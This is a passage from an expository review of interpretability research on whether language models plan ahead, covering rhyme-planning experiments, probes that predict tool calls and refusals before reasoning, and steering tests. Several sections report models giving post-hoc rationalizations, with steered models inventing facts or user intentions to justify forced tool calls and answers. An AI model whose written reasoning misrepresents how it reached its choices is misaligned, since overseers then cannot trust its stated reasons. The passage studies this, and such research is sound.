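Mahale instead repeated the later steps with the same random draws as in the original run, which comes closer to showing what would have happened in that particular run. The useless steps then score exactly zero, but so does the second step in about one run in ten, when the fourth step reverses it and the average of the two is 0.5 either way. The second step still has an effect in these runs, but the fourth cancels it, so a score of zero for a single run doesn't show that a step did nothing.

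Resampling also works only if the model sometimes acts differently from the same starting point. If it takes the same action every time, there is no other action to compare, so the measured effect is zero however much the action matters. A model with a firm plan might behave this way, so resampling may reveal least about the firmest plans.

### Time-series methods applied to activations

Standard Granger tests assume that a series is stationary, meaning that its average, its variability and the relation between neighbouring values stay the same throughout. Activations violate this assumption badly. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the similarity between activations a fixed number of tokens apart changed with their position in the text. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew over the text, and the 500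 preceding activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.2-1B. The information in the activations rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, after more tokens in deeper layers than in shallower ones.

Position can therefore act as a common cause, much as shared trends can make unrelated economic series seem connected. This problem is easier to fix for a language model than for an economy, which has only one history, because a researcher can run the model on thousands of texts and fit a separate forecast for each position or agent step.

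Song and colleagues' method, which uses time-delayed links between features, is close to a Granger test across tokens. They checked it on court opinions, XML code and emails, each of which follows a known pattern, and measured how far the coefficient for the expected link stood out from the rest. For court opinions, the gap was about 20 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary regression on the features. For XML the figures were 8.6 and 0.9, and for emails 2.7 and 0.7. The method is clearly better than the regression at finding such patterns, but the order could come from the text alone, as with "appeals" and "affirmed". The researchers used steering experiments to test what individual features represent, but not to test the links between them.

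Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* describes a test that treats layer depth as time. The test measures whether the output of one attention head, a unit that performs attention within a layer, helps to forecast the output of a head in a later layer beyond what the later head's own past predicts. The paper reports no results and warns that common inputs from the residual stream can produce false links. Another problem is that a head has no past in earlier layers, because it belongs to a single layer and runs once per token. Heads with the same number in different layers, such as head 5 in layer 9 and head 5 in layer 10, are separate units and can't be treated as one head's history.

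Other researchers use correlations to suggest links and then intervene. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) connects features in neighbouring layers if they rise and fall together across the tokens of a prompt. It then ablates the resulting groups and measures how next-token probabilities change. The ablations can show that a group affects the output, but not that every link within it is real.

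*Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing* (He and Toyoizumi, 2023) measured delayed influence directly, without forecasting. The study added random noise to a lower layer of a small model, OPT-125m, and recorded how a higher layer responded at the same token and at later ones. This is an intervention, so a shared cause can't explain the response. However, the study counted a link as causal if its strength was above the median, so half of all possible links would pass however strong or weak they were. That was enough to compare features with many and few incoming links, as the study intended, but it doesn't show how many links the model has.

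A different line of work uses transformers to find causes in data. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* describes the transformer as a nonlinear, time-varying relative of the vector autoregressions that Sims used. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to forecast simulated numerical series and measured how sensitive each forecast was to each past value. These sensitivities recovered the true causal links well. They also proved that an ideal forecaster would recover the links exactly under conditions much like White and Lu's. But these links are between the series the transformer forecasts, so they don't show what causes what inside the transformer.

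None of these studies tests for planning, and there appears to be no published Granger test of planning in a language-model agent. Researchers looking for plans, including Ma and Rui, mostly use probes and then intervene on the activations. This makes sense because researchers who can change an activation directly have little reason to infer its effect from whether it improves a forecast.

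## Rhyming couplets: the same predictive signal with and without a causal role

The last word of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the end of the first line and make sense in context. A writer who thinks about the rhyme only on reaching the last word may find that no rhyming word fits, so it helps to pick the word early and build the line towards it. Rhyme is therefore a good test of planning, because a plan for the last word should affect the words before it. The finished couplet doesn't prove that its writer planned ahead, since an improviser with a large vocabulary will often find a rhyme that fits. But researchers know to look for a plan at the end of the first line, before the model has written any of the second.

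### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line-break token between the two lines. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

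The suppression changed the middle of the line as well as its end, replacing "like a starving", which leads naturally to an animal, with "a powerful", which does not. When the researchers added features for an unrelated word, "rabbit" or "green", in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended in that word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their method may have missed some features, or Haiku may not always plan.

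Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that this evidence comes from a small number of examples and a proprietary model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Several groups have since run similar tests on open models, with more mixed results.

### Readable in three families, used in one model

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They had another model write 1,200 couplets, then cut the second lines short and let each tested model finish them. They trained a separate probe for each layer and position on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the word that would end the second line, and tested the probes on the other 200.

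In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the final word much better than probes at the positions after it, even though the final word came about eight tokens later. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. The line break's advantage over the next position grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero.

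The probe's accuracy is high just before the model starts to write, but this may not be when the model decides on a rhyme, because the last word of the first line already limits the options. A person who saw only "fright" could guess that the next line might end in "night" or "light". Ma and Rui point out that attention may carry information about the last word to the line break without any later computation using it.

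They used activation patching to test whether the model uses this signal. They wrote five pairs of prompts, with the prompts in each pair differing only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied an activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". They generated 20 completions per pair, and each figure below is the percentage of those 100 completions in which the second line rhymed with the other prompt's word when they patched every layer at one position.

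| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, patching at the line break never changed the rhyme more than 7% of the time. Patching one layer at a time gave similar results. At the line break, the rate in Gemma-3-27B peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% interval 48–78%), while it stayed near zero at every layer of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. So a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break in all three models, but changing that activation changes the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

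Ma and Rui also checked that patching was not just disrupting the model. When they replaced the last word's activation with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the second line almost never ended in the other rhyme.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used only five pairs of prompts. Completions of the same prompt are not independent tests, and at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B the rate ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 depending on the pair. The exact rate is uncertain, but the contrast between models is too large for the choice of pairs to explain. The contrast also appeared when Ma and Rui used steering with ten different rhymes. Steering at the line break produced the intended rhyme in 85–95% of completions across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had no clear effect in the other two models.

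Like Gemma-3-27B, the open model Gemma2 9B uses the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme from there, although the model is older and much smaller. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, and they leave open why some models use the line break and others don't, but size alone can't explain it.

### How the rhyme reaches the line break

In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word works well in the early layers and then loses its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break starts to work at about the same depth. Ma and Rui call this a handoff:

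1. In the early layers, the model holds the rhyme information at the position of the last word.
2. In layers 28 and 30, a few attention heads copy it to the line break.
3. In later layers, the model mainly draws on the line break when it writes the second line. Changing the last word's activation then comes too late.

To find these heads, Ma and Rui ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. Three heads attended to almost nothing else, yet patching all three had almost no effect. Patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. No single head had a measurable effect, so a researcher who tested heads one at a time would have concluded that none mattered.

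A stricter version of the experiment isolated the route from the last word through these heads. Ma and Rui ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activation replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted only those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

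Even so, Ma and Rui acknowledge that the information at the line break might matter only when someone inserts it artificially. An experiment by Maar and colleagues makes this less likely. They inserted nothing into Gemma-3-27B, and instead stopped it from attending to certain positions:

- With both the last word and the line break blocked, the model could no longer rhyme well.
- With only the last word blocked, it still rhymed well. The line break must therefore have been supplying the rhyme.
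- With only the line break blocked, it also rhymed well, so it doesn't need the line break either.

The model's second lines led up to their rhymes best when it could use both positions. This resembles the experiments on parietal cortex, which normally contributed to decisions, though other areas could take over.

### Whether the earlier words change too

Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, and their prompts already included the first few words of the second line, so their results don't show whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme. Other groups have tested this.

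Maar and colleagues did this in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, they averaged the activations at the end of 85 first lines. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they added the difference between the two averages at a single token. All the models responded to steering at the last word, and most then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

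They then removed the last word of each second line and asked the model to complete it without the first line, so only the remaining words could indicate the rhyme. In every model, the completions matched the original rhyme more often than chance. When the lines had been written under steering, the completions matched the new rhyme at a similar rate, so steering had also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

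This preparation may not start very early in the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. They examined four couplets at a point where steering changed how the line continued, for instance from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Patching only these two heads recovered 59–93% of the steering effect.

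Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used 985 first lines, and steered the models by weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a new one. The largest model normally rhymed about 60% of the time, and under steering it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then took the second lines it had written with and without steering, removed the last word, and had the model complete them under steering. It produced the new rhyme just as often from both sets of lines. Steering had changed the words before the rhyme, but the changed words did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones.

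In Hanna and Ameisen's account, these models do little planning when they rhyme. The start of the second line depends little on how the line will end. Near the end, features that mark the end of a line of poetry become active, and attention carries the rhyme over from the first line. In a minority of couplets, though, features for a specific word became active in the larger models slightly before the word appeared, such as "night" just before a line ended "in the night".

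Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so the difference probably comes partly from their methods. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, which may have favoured the new rhyme so strongly that the words in between had little effect. Maar and colleagues removed both, so their test could detect a weak effect, including one confined to the last few words. The two results are compatible if the models plan a phrase ahead but seldom a whole line.

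Nainani and colleagues use stricter criteria, which also apply to tasks other than poetry. A feature counts as part of a plan for a later word if it meets two conditions:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature's direction strongly promotes that word.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature changes the next token and at least one token between it and the planned word, and the planned word disappears from the output.

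Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both conditions at any point in the line. The features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote the word. Haiku and Gemma-2-2B can thus both rhyme with the same first line, but only Haiku showed signs of planning the rhyme.

Features can fail this test even when they represent a real plan, because the plan may not change the next token. Haiku's line began "His hunger was" with or without the "rabbit" features. Those features would fail the test at the first three words and pass only at the fourth, which changed from "like" to "a" without them. Nainani and colleagues reduce the risk of missing a plan by repeating the test at each token.

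The researchers also applied the test to 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. It found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive on the rest. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Sometimes the earlier version planned for the wrong thing. In one task it had features for both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one, and it wrote the correct formula once the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features. Finding a plan therefore doesn't show that it is a good plan or the only one.

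### Preparation or by-product?

An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024), distinguishes two possible explanations of why a model's activations predict later words. In *pre-caching*, the model computes information because it will help with later tokens, even though it is useless for the next one. Training can encourage this, because an error at a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier positions. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

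To compare the two, Wu and colleagues trained models "myopically", so that errors at later tokens could not adjust the computations at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use earlier results, but it has no incentive to prepare them. On an artificial task that required calculations in advance, ordinary models learned to prepare and myopic ones did badly. On natural text, the difference was small for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters:

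| Training | Average prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of access to earlier positions. This favoured the breadcrumbs explanation for small models, but pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

More recent evidence also supports breadcrumbs for ordinary text. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) removed features from Gemma 2 2B one at a time and compared the effects on the next token and on later tokens. They also trained simple predictors of words up to a few tokens ahead, which relied more on features that mainly affected the next token than on those that mainly affected later ones. Rofin and colleagues add a third possibility,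 that a feature useful in one place may also appear where it serves no purpose, because a model uses the same weights at every position.

The probe results for couplets can't rule out any of these explanations. The rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B may be a by-product that the models never use. Patching rules out that possibility for Gemma-3-27B, since changing the information changes the rhyme. But patching doesn't rule out breadcrumbs, because later computations use breadcrumbs too.

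Better evidence against breadcrumbs comes from cases where the information affects later words but not the next one. Suppressing "rabbit" didn't change the first three words of Haiku's line, so the feature was probably not there just to help choose "His". This is only one example, though, and the feature might still have made "His" slightly more or less likely. A firmer answer for Gemma-3-27B would require training a myopic version of it, which would be very expensive.

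But a representation can be a breadcrumb and still be part of a plan. The "accountant" features in Hanna and Ameisen's simpler task were immediately useful for choosing "an", so the model could have learned them without any incentive to prepare for later tokens. They were useful, though, *because* they represented a word the model had yet to write. Breadcrumbs are therefore a good reason to doubt a plan inferred from a probe alone, but not one where an intervention shows that the coming word shapes the words before it.

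## Tool calls and answers that can be read before they are written

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer or act, which gives them much more room to prepare than the few words a couplet allows before its rhyme. When such a model works as an agent, its action is often a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something, such as look up the weather. If a probe could predict the tool call before the model had written any reasoning, the reasoning might only justify a choice the model had already made.

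*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for this view. The researchers gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, tasks from two benchmarks, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each task has a request and a list of tools. Depending on the task, the model should either call a tool or do something else, such as ask for missing information or explain that no tool fits. The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call a tool, using activations from the end of the prompt, several points during the reasoning, and the end of the reasoning.

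At the end of the prompt, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the first chapter. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The scores dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and climbed back to nearly 1 by its end. The dip may only mean that the information was harder to find at that token, not that the model had become unsure. These probes read one token at a time, and a token early in the reasoning could be any word, with an activation that mostly reflects the sentence around it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes on single tokens were near chance at predicting a model's final answer from the middle of its reasoning, while probes that combined activations from all the tokens so far did well.

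### What the prompt gives away

The activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt. If a researcher runs the same prompt 100 times and the model calls a tool in 60 of the runs, the activation at that point is the same in all 100, so no probe could use it to predict which runs will end in a call. A high AUROC at that point means that some prompts are much more likely to lead to a call than others, and the probe can distinguish them.

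A person could often tell them apart too. In one task, the user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only tool could set the volume. Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play the song, which anyone who had read the tool list could have predicted. The BFCL tasks came from two collections, one in which the tools never fit the request and one of simple tasks that the tools can solve. If the model behaves sensibly, a probe can do well just by detecting whether a tool fits. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a text baseline, which would show how much of the prediction could be made from the words of the prompt alone.

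Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used the activation at the first token of reasoning to predict whether four reasoning models would refuse a request, and got an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A classifier that saw only the text of that token did little better than chance, so the models weren't simply starting their refusals with a different word. But this control leaves out the prompt. Some requests are much more blatantly harmful than others, so the text of the prompt alone might also predict refusal.

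*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did compare activations with the prompt. In its task, Qwen3-8B follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak up, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. The text baseline was a classifier that used only the words in the prompt, giving more weight to rarer ones.

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.631 |
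| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning | 0.64–0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For at least the first three quarters of the reasoning, the activations predicted the decision about as well as the words of the prompt did. The predictions then improved sharply at the end. This part of the study used only 196 examples, but the improvement is far too large to be noise.

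Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997 on this version, compared with 0.621 for the words. This check shows that the method can find a decision at the end of the prompt when the model has to make one there.

It also shows how weak a text baseline can be. The retrained model's decision depended entirely on the prompt, but a classifier based on individual words could hardly predict it. Activations can therefore beat such a baseline by a wide margin just because they encode the prompt's meaning. A fairer baseline for the tool-call study would be a second language model, trained to predict from the prompt whether the first one will call a tool.

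In the conversation data, the moments for speaking up came from specially written scenarios, while many of the moments for silence came from ordinary dialogue. A probe could score well by telling these sources apart, just as a probe on BFCL could learn which collection a task came from. When Mendi and Bent compared only examples of the same kind, the early signal fell close to the text baseline. But a modest early signal remained when they used complete conversations instead of three-line extracts, so the result depends partly on the kind of prompt.

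A five-way probe predicted what the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition, with an accuracy of 0.506 at the end of the prompt. Its accuracy fell to 0.335 by the end of the reasoning, not far above the 0.29 that probes reached on shuffled labels. The model seems to have identified the kind of situation before it selected a response. A researcher who found only the early signal might have mistaken it for the choice of response.

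The jump to 0.976 may not mark the moment of decision either. By the end of its reasoning, the model may have written something like "I should stay silent", and the probe may be detecting those words. The text baseline can't rule this out, because it used the prompt but not the reasoning. The probe may also be detecting the word the model is about to write.

### The word about to be written

Suppose a model is solving a puzzle whose answer is one of five people, and it will eventually choose Ada. Along the way it writes "It can't be Ben". Just before it writes "Ben", its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. They may or may not also contain "Ada". If the next name were Ada instead, a probe could get the final answer right by detecting the name the model is about to write, without detecting any decision.

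*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated the two with two probes of the same design, trained at the same positions. One predicted the next candidate the model would name, and the other its final answer. In each of 353 puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B had solved correctly, the paper used the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it hadn't yet named the right one.

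| What the probe predicted | Accuracy | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Next candidate named | 0.966 | 0.234 |
| Final answer | 0.221 | 0.186 |

With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The guessing rate for the next candidate named is higher because that candidate is always a wrong one at these positions. A probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would therefore score 1/(K − 1). For five candidates, the two guessing rates are 0.20 and 0.25.

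The final-answer probe was accurate only just before the answer appeared. Its accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. A researcher who tested only the last of these positions might have reported that the model had already chosen its answer.

To check whether the probe was too weak to find the answer earlier, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of its full strength, this signal raised accuracy to 0.317, so the probe could detect quite a faint signal of that kind. It might still have missed an answer that the model encodes differently.

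The researchers also found that replacing an activation could change which candidate the model named next, with almost no effect on its final answer. When the model was about to name one candidate, they replaced the activation in layer 20 with one from another point in the same run, where it had been about to name someone else. The model then named that other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a replacement.

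Han and colleagues point out that the swap's effect on the next name is not very surprising, because the activation just before a word has to carry what the later layers need to produce it. The lack of effect on the answer is more informative, but the swap changed only one position, and the model could recover in the rest of its reasoning. Han and colleagues treat the experiment as exploratory because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

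Their steering experiment failed a preliminary check. They steered the model towards a different candidate at the point where it writes its final answer, which should be the easiest place to change the answer, but the answer didn't change in any of 400 puzzles. If they had skipped this check and found no effect earlier in the reasoning, they might have concluded that the activations there didn't matter. Instead, they drew no conclusion from the steering.

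Some answer probes detect more than the word the model is about to write. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, with a probe that combined activations from all earlier tokens. At positions where the next option the model named was not its final answer, the probe's accuracy beat the baseline by 0.628 for the final answer and by 0.230 for the next option. The probe could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. It was following the model's choice and not just the correct answer, because on the 102 questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

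The researchers can't say why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed at once. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next candidate did not train properly on the puzzles. They caution that this failure doesn't show that the activations lacked the information.

For tool calls, this confound matters most at the end of the reasoning. The model is about to write either the call or the reply, so we would expect a probe to predict which. At the end of the prompt, the next word only begins the reasoning, and the bigger concern is that the probe may be relying on facts about the prompt.

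### Steering from beginning to end

Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to test whether the early signal affects the tool call. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over runs that led to a call, and subtracted the average over runs that didn't. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations to encourage calls, or subtracted it to discourage them. Each figure below comes from 100 new tasks, with the model steered at the highest strength they tried.

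| Model | Benchmark | Calls that steering prevented | Calls that steering produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated task, separating true statements from false ones. This changed none of either model's choices on either benchmark, which is good evidence that the flips came from something specific to the tool-call direction rather than from general disruption.

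It is less clear *what* the direction represents. After steering, Qwen3-4B answered the "baby Shark" request by reasoning that the user might have meant the volume function, and it set the volume to 100. Two other language models, acting as judges, agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of them, the model had likewise justified the call by inventing facts, default values or user intentions.

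Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as the model rationalizing a decision that steering had forced on it. But the direction might represent something like "a suitable tool is available". Strengthening that direction would then make the model mistake the volume function for a suitable tool, and it would call the function *because* of its reasoning. Both interpretations predict the same flips and nearly the same text.

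The timing of the steering is also a problem. The researchers calculated the direction from the end of the prompt, but applied it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote afterwards. The steering was still active when the model wrote the call, so the flips don't show that a decision at the start determined what happened at the end.

The researchers also used large steering strengths, from 4 to 12 for three of the four combinations and from 10 to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. A strength of 1 would move an average "no call" activation to the average "call" activation. If the difference between those averages were the decision, we might expect a strength of 1 to flip most choices. Even at a strength of 4, only 6–16% of Qwen3-4B's choices flipped.

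Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, face the same difficulty and acknowledge it. They gave yes-or-no questions to five models that were not specially trained to reason, and told them to think step by step. Before the reasoning began, probes predicted the answer almost perfectly for questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour. For logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Steering the models along the probes' directions flipped many answers. One model supported its new answer by describing the footballer Lionel Messi as a basketball player.

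Steering along random directions of the same size also flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were reduced to guessing between yes and no. Steering along the probe's direction always flipped more, so it had some effect beyond making the model guess. But Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt, including the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed the model directly towards the words "yes" or "no". They suggest stopping the steering before the final phrase.

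They also think the direction more likely represents a general concept such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", from which the answer follows, than "my answer is yes" itself. If so, the probe detects the model's judgement of the question, and whether that counts as an early decision depends partly on how "decision" is defined.

### Early answers to easy questions

Researchers can also look for early commitment without probes, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of their 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning. But when the researchers inserted reasoning with a mistake in it, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model, which shows that an answer available early can still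 change.

Boppana and colleagues tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At many points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

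On MMLU, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. On GPQA, the harder benchmark, the written reasoning seems to have progressed at about the same rate as the model's internal reasoning.

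Boppana and colleagues let the text reader reply "N/A" if the reasoning hadn't pointed to an answer, so that it wouldn't solve the question itself. This is a sensible way to measure what the reasoning reveals, but it means the reader isn't a text baseline in the sense used here. A capable reader allowed to use the question could have predicted many of the MMLU answers immediately, so the probe's early success may show little more than that the model knew the answer.

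Boppana and colleagues also ran a test similar in spirit to Granger's, checking whether sudden shifts in the probe's prediction came before or after the model wrote that it was reconsidering. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift. This pattern did not hold on GPQA, and for GPT-OSS the order was reversed. Changing the length of the window or the size of the shift also changed the results considerably. Testing only DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU could have led researchers to conclude that internal changes of mind cause the written ones.

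In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Its position depended mostly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13–23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

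The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems by up to five each. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they altered 20% before it. The comparison is slightly unfair, because in the second case they also removed the reasoning after the boundary, where the model might have noticed the errors. Still, the large difference suggests that much of the later checking had little effect on the answer.

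Scalena and colleagues note that forcing a model to answer is itself an intervention, because it pushes the model to commit when it might have continued reasoning. The boundary marks where the model can first give the answer if forced to. The actual commitment may come earlier. In resampling experiments by Bogdan and colleagues, a sentence that set out a plan could commit the model to a calculation it had not yet done.

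Whether a model will refuse also seems to be settled early in its reasoning. When Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off after 20% and generated eight responses from each shortened version, the responses nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Later sentences often sounded like deliberation, but most of them came when the outcome was already almost certain.

Results look very different on harder problems. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a task called Parity, in which a model must say whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Counting part of the list doesn't settle the answer, since one remaining digit can reverse it. The paper used a probe to try to read the answer from the model's activations as it counted.

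| Model | After the second-to-last digit | After the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on these tasks | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Guessing would score 0.50. The prompt contained the whole list, so the answer was fixed from the start, but the probe couldn't find it until the model had finished counting. Xu and colleagues did find early signals on questions about common sense and general knowledge. But these signals were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning, so they look more like a hunch than the result of a worked-out plan.

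One of their results shows how easily a fact about the prompt can be mistaken for a plan. On Parity, early activations predicted how long the reasoning would be, but a longer list takes longer to count, and the list's length is visible in the prompt. In another task, the model had to find a path through a network. Early activations predicted the length of its reasoning poorly there, because that length depended on the path, not on the size of the input.

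These studies therefore seem to disagree mostly because their tasks differ. If a model can answer in one pass through its layers, the answer is often readable before the reasoning starts. If it needs intermediate steps, the answer tends to appear when those steps are complete. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats the early encoding of answers as established, but notes that reading it well requires probes trained on labelled examples, and that methods without such training mostly fail. It is unclear how much of the answer the model has already worked out and how much the probe infers from clues in the activations.

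### Controls that tell them apart

To rule out that a probe is only detecting a fact about the prompt, a researcher needs a strong text baseline and examples that all come from the same source. It also helps to test the probe where that fact doesn't match the model's behaviour. For tool calls, this means tasks where the model calls an unsuitable tool or fails to call a suitable one. A probe that detects the model's choice, rather than which tools are suitable, will still predict the model's behaviour correctly on these tasks, as the answer probe did when Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers.

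A probe's high score in the last few tokens before an action is very weak evidence of planning by itself, because the probe may only be detecting a word the model is about to write. To rule this out, a researcher can train a second probe at the same position to predict what the model will mention next, or test only positions before the model has named any of the possible answers.

Neither control can show that the model has decided, because a strong leaning would pass both. It is similarly unclear whether the readiness potential in people reflects a decision or a leaning. Rerunning the model from the end of the prompt gives some idea of how firm the leaning is. If the model calls a tool in 60 of 100 reruns, it had not decided by the end of the prompt. If it calls one in all 100, it may have decided by then, or it may have reached the same choice through its reasoning each time because the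 prompt left only one sensible option.

An intervention could separate these last two possibilities, but it would have to be brief. The researcher would change the activations only at the end of the prompt, by an amount that occurs naturally, and make no further changes, much as Ma and Rui did with the line break in couplets. The researcher would also need to test an unrelated direction as a control and show that the method can change the tool call when applied just before it. If the early change still altered the call many sentences later, the early activations would have a causal role in the choice. The next step would be to check whether the model still judged the available tools correctly. If it did, the change probably affected the choice itself, but if it made errors such as judging that a volume control could play songs, the change probably affected how it interpreted the prompt.

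## A written plan followed through an agent's household tasks

Researchers can also ask an agent to write down its plan before it acts, so that they know what the plan says and can delete it from the text to see what changes. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) does this in ALFWorld, a simulated household that exists only as text. The agent gets a task, such as heating a tomato and putting it somewhere, then types one action at a time and reads replies like "You arrive at countertop 1."

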